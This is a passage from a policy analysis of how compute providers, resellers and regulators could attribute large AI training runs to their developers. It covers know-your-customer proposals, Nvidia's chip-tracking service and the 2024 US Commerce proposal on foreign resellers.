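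On these estimates, the largest run of this kind grew about sevenfold between late 2024 and March 2026. At that pace, one would reach the European threshold in about 2028. That forecast is weak because it rests on only two data points, one of which depends on an assumed amount of text. The developers of the largest models will presumably have moved well beyond 10^26 by 2028. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) argues that decentralized training may be further along than many researchers realize. For now, a regulator will probably find any run above either threshold in a large cluster with a fast internal network.

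Training runs over the internet raise a separate attribution problem because many people supply the machines. If a volunteer rents a server on Vast.ai to help train Covenant-72B, Vast.ai's records identify the volunteer. On the definition used here, the organisers would be the trainer, since they decide on the run and presumably control the finished model. Their list of contributors would be the best way to link the rentals to the model. The organisers of INTELLECT-1 and of Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter run that was still under way in March 2026, approved participants in advance, so they should know who contributed. Covenant-72B was open to anyone, so its organisers may have only account names for some contributors.

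The definition may not fit some future projects. In a 2025 public run, participants trained different parts of a 7.5-billion-parameter model in sequence. *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes methods under which no participant ever obtains all the parameters. With these methods, the organisers would still choose what to train, but it might be hard to say that anyone controlled the resulting model in the usual sense.

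### One developer behind several accounts

A developer can spread a model's training compute across several accounts without splitting any single run over the internet. It may rent whole clusters from different providers and use each for a different stage, such as generating synthetic text for the model to learn from, the main training run, or fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). Each stage needs fast links within its cluster, but finished files can move between clusters over an ordinary connection. The law may still add the compute from these stages together. The preamble to the European AI Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment towards a model's training compute, and California's frontier-AI law counts later fine-tuning.

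Suppose a developer uses 7.2 million H100-hours for its main run, or 9×10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. Its subsidiary spends another 600,000 hours generating training text, and a contractor spends 400,000 fine-tuning the model. The total is 8.2 million hours, or just over 10^25 operations. If the developer forgot to count the subsidiary's and contractor's usage, it could report the wrong figure in good faith.

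The subsidiary's account would be fairly easy to link to the developer if its provider recorded the ultimate parent. That record wouldn't identify the developer behind a contractor's account, because the developer doesn't own the contractor. The evidence connecting them is the service contract and the invoices the developer paid, which the two companies hold and the marketplace doesn't. A contractor might also treat TensorDock's declaration that the customer is buying for itself as a formality, since the contractor is the one using the GPUs, even though the finished model belongs to its client.

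Shared facts can connect a developer's accounts, but most of them have innocent explanations.

| Shared fact | Who may hold it | An ordinary reason for it | Weight as evidence of one training effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ultimate parent | Providers that ask for it, company registers | A group's subsidiaries develop unrelated products | Strong for ownership, weak for joint work |
| Same card, bank account or invoice address | Platform, payment company | A purchasing office or accountant pays for several teams or clients | Moderate |
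| Same person on several accounts | Platforms | A freelance engineer works for several companies | Moderate |
| Same internet address at login | Platforms, sometimes hosts | People share an office, a university network or a private network service | Weak alone |
| Same software setup | Hosts, perhaps platforms | Thousands of renters use the same public template | Very weak |
| Heavy, constant traffic between the rented machines | Operators | The machines share a storage system or serve one product | Strong if it lasts for weeks |
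| A service contract or invoice naming the developer | Developer and contractor | The contractor did other work for the client | Strong if it covers the same dates and GPUs |

Matching dates are also a weak clue, because many companies start renting when a new generation of chips becomes available. Developers also have many reasons to keep accounts separate. Teams have their own budgets, foreign subsidiaries employ their own staff, customers may want their data to stay in one country, and cloud companies give free credits to start-ups that open an account. When GPUs are scarce, a developer may rent from whoever has them, as OpenAI seems to have done.

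An authority that searched every account would have many false matches to check. If a matching rule wrongly flagged 1% of Vast.ai's 120,000 users, investigators would have to examine 1,200 accounts on one platform. They could first narrow the search to accounts that used a lot of compute. An account would need 80,000 H100-hours, or about $240,000 at the same $3 price per H100-hour, to supply 1% of a run of 10^25 operations. Ignoring accounts below that level would miss a run made up entirely of smaller pieces, but such a run would need more than a hundred accounts and would face all the technical problems of scattered training.

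An authority could save work by starting with the developer. It could require the developer to list every account that contributed to a model, including those of subsidiaries and contractors, with the provider's name, account number, dates and GPU-hours. Each provider could then confirm the entries for its own accounts, and the authority could limit its search for shared facts to large accounts that no developer had listed. A contractor's account would be the easiest to omit, and an auditor would be most likely to find it through the developer's payments to suppliers.

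## Proposals that compute providers identify customers and workloads

Most of the customer checks in the earlier cases exist because a platform feared fraud or a bank feared losing money. Since 2023, researchers have proposed a legal duty for compute providers to check customers who train very large models. In 2026 Nvidia also began imposing its own conditions on cloud companies that use its chips. The researchers' proposals work well when the trainer rents directly from the company that runs the machines, but they contain little about resellers.

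### A customer check triggered by compute

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require compute providers to run a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme modelled on banking. They suggested that the requirement start at the total number of operations used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, and that the government review this threshold regularly. They gave no number, but a common estimate for GPT-4 is about 2×10^25 operations, which lies between the European threshold and California's.

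The provider would record the customer's name, proof of incorporation, address, directors, board members and tax number. For everyone who ultimately owns or controls the customer, it would record a full name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. It would check these details against official registries, ask what the compute was for, and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile to the government. Warning signs would include appearing on a sanctions list, having funding of unclear origin, or requesting far more compute than leading models need.

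A provider can't always tell in advance how much a customer will use, so Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off any customer that reached it without completing the checks. They expected few surprises, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through sales staff. Resellers weaken this safeguard. If the two resellers in the invented run of 10^26 operations had applied these warnings to a 10^26 threshold, the 60% of hours rented through reseller A would have triggered only the first warning. The 40% rented through reseller B would have triggered none, and neither reseller would have had to require the checks.

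Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times the compute of its final training run. A customer could therefore also reach a threshold of 10^26 operations with a final run of only 2.5×10^25 to 5×10^25.

Egan and Heim define a compute provider as an entity that gives access to computing power and infrastructure, which is broad enough to include a reseller. But their list of requirements mentions intermediaries only once, in a line saying that the provider should investigate, when relevant, "details of sublessors of the compute". A sublessor is a tenant that rents its capacity on to someone else. Read literally, this line covers the sublessor but not the company that rents from it, although Egan and Heim probably meant both. They don't specify which details the provider should collect, whether it should add up the compute used by everyone who rents through a tenant,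 or what it should do if the tenant refuses to name them. In a footnote, they suggest that the government could search the dark web for undisclosed resale of large amounts of compute. That might catch criminals, but not companies that resell openly, such as Prime Intellect and SF Compute.

### Checking the work as well as the customer

Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024, proposing that providers not only keep records but also protect customers' models from theft, check what large customers are doing, and withhold compute from those that break the rules. For example, before opening a cluster for a reportable run, a provider could ask the developer for proof that it had notified the government.

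Heim and colleagues built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs and required owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report their size and location. It gave providers duties only towards foreign customers, and the proposal would extend these to American customers, since a domestic developer could equally produce a dangerous model. Providers already keep most of the records this would require. For customers with the means and motive to hide their identity, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers commission intelligence reports on the customer and its owners, as banks sometimes do for risky clients.

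Heim and colleagues mention resellers only when describing the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to cover them. They focus on companies that own and operate data centres, and their diagrams place a single provider between the AI company and the regulator. They discuss at length how a developer might split a training run between providers, but not what happens when one provider is another's customer. This was already common when they wrote, since Microsoft accounted for most of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024.

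### Later proposals and Nvidia's quota

The 2025 and 2026 proposals from Baker and colleagues and from Avellar and Grunewald focus on measurement. They would make the count more reliable, but even an exact count is of limited use if the named customer is a reseller.

Nvidia's own rules come closer to a duty to identify customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has told the cloud companies in its partner programme to reserve at least 51% of what they sell for non-Chinese customers. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally, through sales and regional teams, and hasn't confirmed or denied it. It applies to new deals, not existing leases.

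To follow this rule, a partner has to decide which of its customers are Chinese. Spring is registered in Singapore but belongs to ByteDance, so its classification depends on whether the partner looks at the customer or its ultimate parent. If a Singaporean reseller rented the same chips and served a Chinese lab, a partner that looked only at its direct customer could count the hours towards the non-Chinese 51%. Tom's Hardware doesn't report how Nvidia defines a Chinese firm, or whether it measures the share in GPU-hours, revenue or chips.

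### Telling training from other work

A provider can begin to recognise large training runs without reading a customer's code or data, most simply by checking whether the customer has enough linked chips for long enough. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak. That seems too high, because at 34% of the chip's usual peak speed, 60,000 H100s would complete about 1.6×10^26 operations in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough. A provider that used 60,000 as its cut-off would miss a customer who passed 10^26 operations with 40,000 chips.

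Size and duration show only what a customer could have done, but the provider can learn more from how the machines behave. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same step and exchange results after each one, so their activity is fairly steady and the traffic between servers is heavy and regular, while little data enters or leaves the data centre. A model that answers users' questions produces traffic to and from the internet, and its chips are busier when more people are using it. Power draw tends to follow the same patterns. Counters inside the chip can also show which number formats it is using, which helps to distinguish AI from scientific computing.

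Heim and colleagues outlined how a provider might turn these signs into a routine check. The provider would first list the few types of cluster it sells that are large enough for a major training run. It would then run known jobs on them, record the readings, and set thresholds or train a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories). Each large customer would declare what it intended to do, and the provider would compare the declaration with readings from the customer's jobs and investigate doubtful cases.

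Their evidence that this would work is encouraging but indirect. Researchers at MIT published readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and a classifier trained on this data identified which of ten model designs a job used with 95% accuracy. Telling whether a developer is training a model or running a finished one is a different problem. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on scientific computing jobs, some using only power readings. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers mostly generated the examples themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' jobs would be more varied.

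A classifier that is right 95% of the time, both on reportable training runs and on other jobs, could still produce mostly false alarms. If a provider used it to check 1,000 jobs, ten of which were reportable, it would flag nine or ten of those and about 50 others, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. Screening by cluster size first would greatly reduce the number of false alarms, because most of the non-reportable jobs would never reach the classifier.

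A customer could try to disguise training by using unusual number formats, adding outside traffic or leaving chips partly idle. Heim and colleagues expect this to be expensive. If a disguise wasted a fifth of the computation, the hypothetical run of 80 million H100-hours would need another 20 million, which would cost about $60 million at $3 an hour. Few developers would pay that to avoid filing a report, though one that expected the authorities to stop its run might.

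Ordinary changes in how developers train models may be a bigger problem. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that new methods would change the signs used to classify workloads, so providers would have to update their classifiers. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from their scores. Much of this training consists of running the model, so it may look like ordinary use.

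### Virtual machines, whole servers and whole clusters

How much a provider can see depends on what it rents out. It may rent out virtual machines, which it manages through a hypervisor. Each is a software-defined share of a server, or sometimes the whole server. It may instead rent out bare-metal servers or an entire cluster, where a large tenant also runs the system that assigns jobs to machines.

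| What the tenant rents | What the provider can measure | What is hard or impossible for it to see | How well it could recognise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Hours, power, network traffic, often activity inside the chips | Code and data | Best, if the job is large enough to matter |
| Whole servers (bare metal) | Hours, power, traffic between servers | Activity inside the chips, unless the tenant agrees | Fairly well from steady power and regular traffic |
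| An entire cluster run by the tenant | Number of chips, lease dates, power, perhaps traffic leaving the site | Which jobs or customers used which servers, and internal traffic if the tenant also runs the network | Poorly if the tenant mixes several customers' jobs |

Heim and colleagues describe the first two arrangements. The last row is an inference from who would control the equipment, though contracts may divide that control differently. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave covers bare metal and limits the statistics CoreWeave may collect, so a provider may know less about a major AI lab's work than about a small customer's virtual machine.

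### The operator and the seller

Heim and colleagues' routine assumes that the company with the power and network readings can also ask the customer what it is using the chips for. If Google rents GPUs from CoreWeave and sells the time to OpenAI, CoreWeave probably has the readings, but its contract is with Google. If CoreWeave asked Google to declare its intended use, Google could truthfully answer that it was reselling the capacity. CoreWeave could not use its readings to disprove that answer, which would be true whether OpenAI was training a model, serving users or leaving the chips idle.

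Google could ask OpenAI for a proper declaration of its workload but might not have the measurements to check it. Google would know OpenAI's name, the hours of compute it sold and perhaps the software it supplied. If OpenAI managed its own servers, Google might know only what OpenAI chose to tell it about the work.

Google could pass the declaration to CoreWeave with the order number instead of OpenAI's name. CoreWeave would compare it with the readings for those servers and return a result, which Google would attach to OpenAI's record. An authority could then learn that a named customer had probably trained a model, while CoreWeave would not know who the customer was. This would not work if Google moved several customers between the same servers without telling CoreWeave when, because a mixture of one customer's training and another's chatbot traffic could resemble neither.

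### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Chip makers can also collect readings directly from chips they have sold. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that NVIDIA (2026) made generally available in May, uses a small program on each server to send readings to an Nvidia cloud service. The program tracks power, temperature, hardware faults, and whether the server's drivers and firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) are consistent. It also records how busy the chips are and how well the links between them work, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The program can't switch a chip off. A dashboard shows operators their machines, grouped by physical site or cloud environment.

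Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence service as a voluntary tool. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Bloomberg reported in early November 2026 that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, which get preferred access to chips. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the service (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia also said that it would apply the new US rules on remote access to chips worldwide.

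The main purpose of Nvidia's tracking software is to find smuggled hardware. Bloomberg had found Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. The software can estimate a chip's location from the time that messages take to travel between it and servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending it a message, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a congested network could have delayed it.

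The test also needs proof that the right chip is answering, since a machine in Singapore could otherwise reply for one in Shanghai. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service can cryptographically confirm that Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips are genuine. The article doesn't list this feature for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will check locations during audits.

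It is also unclear who will see the results. The readings go to a service Nvidia runs, but Tom's Hardware reported before the November 30 announcement that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. TecnoAndroid describes cloud companies using the service to show BIS where their chips are. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia would handle verification and has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

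The published data categories don't include who rented a chip. If Nscale had enrolled its cluster in Norway in 2025, the service could have shown 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord, with Nscale as their operator. It would not have named Spring, or ByteDance, which was a further step removed. TecnoAndroid points out that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. The same gap weakens Nvidia's defence of its dealings with Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". An accurate count would be good evidence against smuggling, but it would not show how many hours Alibaba had used.

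The service could still improve a cross-check by showing when chips were busy. At Glomfjord, Nvidia's readings would have helped to establish, independently of Nscale's logs, whether Spring used the hours it paid for. An authority would also need Nscale's record of which tenant had those servers. The busy-time figure that GPU software commonly reports would need careful interpretation, because it usually measures the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all, and a chip can be busy all day while completing only a third of the operations it could.

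A lab could in principle put its own name in Nvidia's system. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the service is also free to customers who rent GPUs, so a tenant could enrol its rented machines. But tenants may resist the monitoring, perhaps because they don't want to share their activity with a supplier that also trains its own models. On bare metal the tenant controls the software, so a neocloud would need a contract clause to keep Nvidia's program running.

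Coverage is also limited. Nvidia counts more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs in the service. Tencent alone has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from Oracle, a large American cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware. A requirement for neoclouds outside the United States would apparently not cover that deal, and it would not cover CoreWeave either.

### Objections to the proposals

Cloud companies sell privacy, and some design services so that even they can't inspect a customer's data. Egan and Heim expected the industry to react strongly to any scheme that threatened this privacy, but argued that providers could do the basic check with the chip type and hours already on the bill. Heim and colleagues would also have providers report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For more detailed questions, they hoped to use confidential computing,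 in which a protected area of the chip produces a signed statement about a job without revealing its contents. Nobody had fully tested that approach for this purpose when they wrote.

These replies protect a developer's code and data, but a reseller may be more worried about its customer list. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Two resellers could use it to discover that they were supplying the same developer. The technique finds only matching entries, so both lists would again need the ultimate parent's identifier. Competitors that share customer information may also break US antitrust law, so Egan and Heim asked for official guidance and pointed out that US regulators had already accepted the sharing of information about cyberattacks.

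Foreign customers also worry that an American provider might pass their records to the US government. For customers based in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers report to the customer's own government. That would be simple when a French developer rents from Microsoft. At Glomfjord, a British company ran chips in Norway for a Singaporean tenant with a Chinese parent, so it isn't obvious which government should have received the report.

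The cost of compliance is a fair worry. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, but argue that a compute scheme would affect only a few customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars, and a few providers that could afford the work. Their argument is convincing for the market they describe, but less so for a chain that includes a dealer or small reseller, which might handle one reportable order in several years and have no compliance staff. Heim and colleagues recognise that rules could strengthen the hyperscalers at smaller companies' expense, and suggest that public standards bodies support free, open-source tools.

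Customers might also move to countries with weaker rules. Both papers call for international standards and note that the United States has leverage because it could withhold advanced chips from countries or companies that refuse to take part. There is some evidence that customers look elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot discussed renting Blackwell systems in Europe after the White House accused it of using restricted chips in Thailand. One source said the talks covered clusters of at least 8,000 GPUs for running finished models.

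Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds shows that a chip supplier can impose conditions across borders faster than governments can negotiate a common rule. The requirement would still apply if Moonshot rented from a European neocloud, but it would cover only the chips' location and condition. The neocloud would still have to establish who its tenant was, and if Moonshot rented through a reseller, the neocloud's contract would name the reseller.

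## The 2024 US proposal to cover foreign resellers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model. The proposal carried out Donald Trump's January 2021 executive order against hackers who rent American servers and Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

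Commerce proposed to cover foreign resellers mainly because of hackers. A hacker can rent a server, use it for an attack and move to another before investigators catch up. If the hacker rents through a foreign reseller that doesn't record its customers' identities, investigators may find nobody who can identify the hacker. Commerce designed the customer checks for that problem, so they would have recorded who opened an account but not how much compute the account used.

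### Who was a provider and who was a reseller

The proposal concerned "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. It covered both virtual machines and bare metal, so it would have applied to most GPU rentals. A US provider was any US person offering such a service. US persons included companies organised under American law, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Commerce left out American providers' foreign subsidiaries after companies argued in an earlier consultation that including them would go beyond the 2021 order.

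The proposal defined a reseller as anyone who held an account in order to offer the service to a third party. Commerce treated American resellers as providers, so each would need a customer identification programme, although a reseller could adopt its supplier's programme by agreement. Foreign resellers were foreign persons who had set up an account to provide all or part of the service to others. Commerce planned to regulate them through their American suppliers.

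The definition of a provider had no minimum size. Read literally, it would have included any US person offering processing power, even a hobbyist who lists a gaming PC on Vast.ai. Vast.ai would presumably have been a provider too, because it opens the accounts, but it could have pointed out that the rental contract is between the host and the renter. The Blockchain Association (2024), a trade group, had a similar worry about people who run the computers behind cryptocurrencies, and told Commerce that it understood them to be neither providers nor resellers.

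The reseller duties would have applied only to US services, meaning those owned by a US person or run on American soil. Nscale, a British company renting out its own chips in Norway, would not have had to identify Spring or ByteDance to the Commerce Department. Indosat would not have had to identify INF Tech in Indonesia either, even though both companies rented out American-designed chips. The proposal would probably have covered Tencent's deal with Oracle for GPUs in Southeast Asia if Oracle itself had signed, but perhaps not if a foreign subsidiary had owned the chips and rented them out.

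### The flow-down duty

Before selling to a new foreign reseller, a US provider would have had to notify Commerce that the reseller had a written customer identification programme. Under the programme, the reseller would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, the IP addresses used to manage the account, and the names of any beneficial owners. It would verify the customer's identity, with documents or by other means, before opening the account. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

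These records would have been awkward to cross-check. The list did not include company registration numbers, and Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. A beneficial owner also had to be an individual who substantially controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. If Spring had been a reseller's customer, the file would have contained Spring's name, its Singapore address and perhaps the names of a few executives. It would not have had to name ByteDance unless ByteDance paid the bills. Two resellers serving two ByteDance subsidiaries could therefore have had complete files with no entry in common.

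Once the reseller was selling, the US provider would have had to file a yearly certification describing the reseller's programme and listing all of the provider's foreign resellers. An authority tracing a GPU rental would then at least have known which intermediaries to ask. Commerce could also have requested a copy of any reseller's written programme, which the provider would have had to supply within ten calendar days. The copy would have described the reseller's procedures but not named its customers. To get those names from the reseller, an investigator would still have needed a legal demand enforceable in the reseller's country.

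If a provider received evidence that a reseller had no programme, ignored its own, or wasn't making a good-faith effort to prevent hacking, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not have protected itself by choosing not to ask.

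The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted that the US provider would be responsible for enforcement against foreign resellers. This was practical because an American agency would struggle to fine a reseller in Malaysia but could have made an American company cut off the reseller's supply. The provider would lose the revenue, much as Macquarie would have lost its loan repayments if it had stopped Nscale from serving Spring. Unlike Macquarie, however, the provider could have been fined for doing nothing. The maximum civil penalty per violation was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If reseller A in the two-reseller example had bought its 48 million GPU-hours at $3 each, twice the value would have been $288 million. Wilful violations could also have led to a criminal fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

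One provision of the proposal would have required foreign resellers to recheck their customers' information periodically, but two others listing the same duties left this out. A provider could have asked Commerce to exempt it, or a particular foreign reseller, from the customer checks if it had a good enough programme for detecting abuse. The exemption would not have covered reports of AI training.

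### Reports of AI training

A US provider would also have had to report any transaction that it knew had led, or could lead, to a foreign person training a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. Commerce planned to define such models in later rules, possibly with a compute threshold, so the proposal itself set no such threshold.

This duty would also cover such models when a foreign reseller's customer trained them. The reseller would report to the US provider, which would pass the report to Commerce.

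| Event | Who files | With whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's foreign customer trains a covered model | US provider | Commerce | 15 days after the transaction or after learning of it |
| A foreign reseller's customer does so | Foreign reseller | US provider | 15 days after the transaction or after learning of it |
| The provider receives the reseller's report | US provider | Commerce | 30 days after the transaction |
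| Commerce asks for more information | US provider | Commerce | 15 days after the request |
| The provider learns of a mistake in a report | US provider | Commerce | 15 days after learning of it |

A reseller's deadline for telling its provider about a covered training run could fall after the provider's own deadline. For example, a reseller that learned on day 40 that a sale had led to such a run would have had until day 55 to tell its provider, but the provider's deadline would have passed on day 30.

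Each report would have identified the customer with much the same details as the customer checks. It would also have given the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, and main type of AI chip. It would have described the customer's security practices and any theft of model weights (a model's learned parameters) in the previous four years. This is most of what a cross-check needs, and the main thing missing was an order number linking the reseller's sale to the hours the chip owner billed.

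Unlike the customer checks, the training reports would have required a reseller to give its supplier the names of some of its largest customers. If a provider found that a foreign reseller wasn't filing the reports, it would first have asked for an explanation and then suspended the service until the reseller gave adequate assurances.

Commerce's proposal also covered training on someone else's behalf. In one of its examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company, using machines in a third company's building. The American company, not the building's owner, would have to report the run. This would have helped identify developers who use contractors, since a contractor's account may not otherwise show who it is working for.

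### Where the duty stopped

Suppose an American chip owner rents GPUs to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a reseller in Malaysia, which rents them to a foreign developer. The developer trains a model with just over 10^26 operations, and Commerce has set its threshold at 10^26.

The chip owner has to make sure that the Singaporean reseller has a customer identification programme. Under it, the Singaporean reseller identifies its customer, the Malaysian reseller, and records that company's owners, payments and internet addresses. The developer is the Malaysian reseller's customer, and parts of the document differ on whether anyone would have had to make that reseller record the developer's name.

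In the introduction to the proposal, Commerce described a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at a US provider. This description excludes the Malaysian reseller, which has no such account. But the definition in the proposed regulation covered any foreign person who had set up an account to pass the service on, without specifying whose customer that person had to be. The Malaysian reseller fits this definition. The regulation also applied to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resellers, and the 2021 order mentioned sub-lessees.

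The narrower reading fits the rest of the proposal better. Nothing in it would have required the Singaporean reseller to impose a programme on its own resellers. The chip owner's remedy was to close the offending reseller's account, but the Malaysian company had no account with it. On the wider reading, the chip owner would have been responsible for a company it had no contract with and might never have heard of. Commerce could have settled the question with one clause requiring foreign resellers to pass the duty on.

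The training reports would not have filled the gap reliably. If the Singaporean reseller knew what the developer was doing, its sale to the Malaysian reseller could count as a transaction that might lead to a covered model, in which case it would have had to report. But the form required the name of the foreign customer, which was the Malaysian reseller, so Commerce would have had to ask a follow-up question to learn who the developer was.

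The duty would have started again at any American company in the chain, because Commerce treated American resellers as providers. The gap therefore appeared only where one foreign reseller sold to another.

| Companies between the American chip owner and the trainer | Who would have identified the trainer | Route of a training report |
|---|---|---|
| None, foreign trainer | Chip owner | Chip owner to Commerce |
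| Foreign reseller, foreign trainer | Foreign reseller | Reseller to chip owner to Commerce |
| American reseller, foreign trainer | American reseller | Reseller to Commerce |
| American reseller, then foreign reseller, foreign trainer | Foreign reseller | Foreign reseller to American reseller to Commerce |
| Two foreign resellers in a row, foreign trainer | Unclear, perhaps nobody | Unclear, and the report might name only the second reseller |
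| Any resellers, American trainer | Nobody, once the seller had established that the customer and its owners were American | None |

Resellers can also work side by side, each supplying part of the same training run. Suppose that in the earlier example reseller A is Singaporean, reseller B is American and the developer is French. A would have reported through the chip owner, and B directly to Commerce. The duty depended on the size of the model, not on each seller's share, so A could not have ignored the run because its own part was only 6×10^25 operations. But the duty applied to A only if it knew, or had good reason to believe, that the rest of the run was happening elsewhere. A customer's use of about 22,000 GPUs for 90 days might have given A good reason to believe this.

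If both resellers reported, each would have estimated the operations in the whole run, and Commerce would have received two reports of 10^26 operations. It could easily have spotted the duplicate if both named the same company. But if the developer had used its French company with A and an Irish subsidiary with B, Commerce might have counted the model twice.

### American trainers

Once a provider had verified that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the proposal would no longer have applied to the account. Providers would have had to report training runs only in transactions by or for a foreign person. OpenAI could therefore have trained a model of any size on CoreWeave's GPUs, renting them directly or through Microsoft or Google, and none of these companies would have had to report the run.

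A foreign developer's American subsidiary counted as a US person, but its account would still have been subject to the identity checks because foreign individuals controlled it. A training run for its parent would have been reportable as work on a foreign person's behalf. It is doubtful whether the duty to report would have applied if the subsidiary trained a model for its own use.

The proposal excluded American trainers because of the law behind it. Both executive orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate transactions in a national emergency. CCIA, a trade association whose members include major American cloud providers, argued in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that the Act does not cover transactions without a foreign element. It thought Commerce had already gone too far, because a provider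 would have to check every customer to find out which were foreign. Whether or not a court would have agreed, Heim and colleagues' idea of extending reports to American developers would probably need a different law.

### Comments on the proposal

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the proposal (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, 2024). Eleven associations, including CCIA, the US Chamber of Commerce and a Japanese electronics group, signed a joint letter. Another signatory, i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, said it was asking Commerce to reconsider. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, agreed with the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but called the proposed solutions ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

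BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, made the most direct objection to the reseller duties. It argued that providers cannot see into a reseller's environment and so cannot judge whether the reseller is making a good-faith effort to prevent misuse, and it asked Commerce to drop the requirement to close accounts for that reason. The objection is reasonable for the vague good-faith standard but much weaker for the basic duty. A provider can check that a reseller has a written programme without seeing inside its systems, and it had to act only after receiving evidence of a failure.

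BSA also said that providers lacked some of the information required for training reports, such as whether a customer's model weights had been stolen, and could not reliably tell what a customer was using a large amount of compute for. It recommended replacing Commerce's open-ended definition with a threshold of 10^26 operations, even though a threshold would catch some harmless work and miss some powerful smaller models.

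BSA's legal objection was more serious. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud providers from giving the government customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, and BSA argued that routine training reports would violate it. By BSA's own account, the Act is more lenient about giving private parties records other than the contents of communications. So a reseller might have been allowed to tell its American supplier who was training a model, but the supplier might not have been allowed to pass that on to Commerce.

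To avoid the conflict, BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own compute use to the US government, with providers checking only that they had done so. This would suit a reseller, which could ask its customer for proof of the report without sending the customer's name to its supplier. But the government would have no independent figure to check the report against unless it could also obtain the provider's billed hours. For the longer term, BSA proposed that developers report to their home governments, which would share the information with each other.

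CCIA was more concerned about the resellers' customers. Foreign resellers would have had to keep records on them even when the servers were outside the United States, and some governments might have demanded those records to find dissidents or journalists. The risk was real because the checks would have applied to every foreign customer, including people with small or free accounts. A scheme limited to orders worth tens of millions of dollars, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would avoid most of this risk. CCIA's warning that criminals would use stolen identities also applies more to someone renting one server than to a developer negotiating over thousands of GPUs.

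*Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a summary by the law firm Akin, reported a fear that AI developers would move to non-US providers to avoid the checks. Some could have done so without changing country, by renting from a non-US company that owned chips in the same country.

Commerce did not know how many American companies the proposal would affect and estimated between 25 and 1,837. It counted about 25 providers and, lacking a better figure, used the number of American telecommunications resellers, 1,812, as an upper limit on the number of cloud resellers. It also asked whether small resellers would find it harder to set up a programme, and how difficult it would be for providers to end contracts with foreign resellers.

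### What became of the proposal

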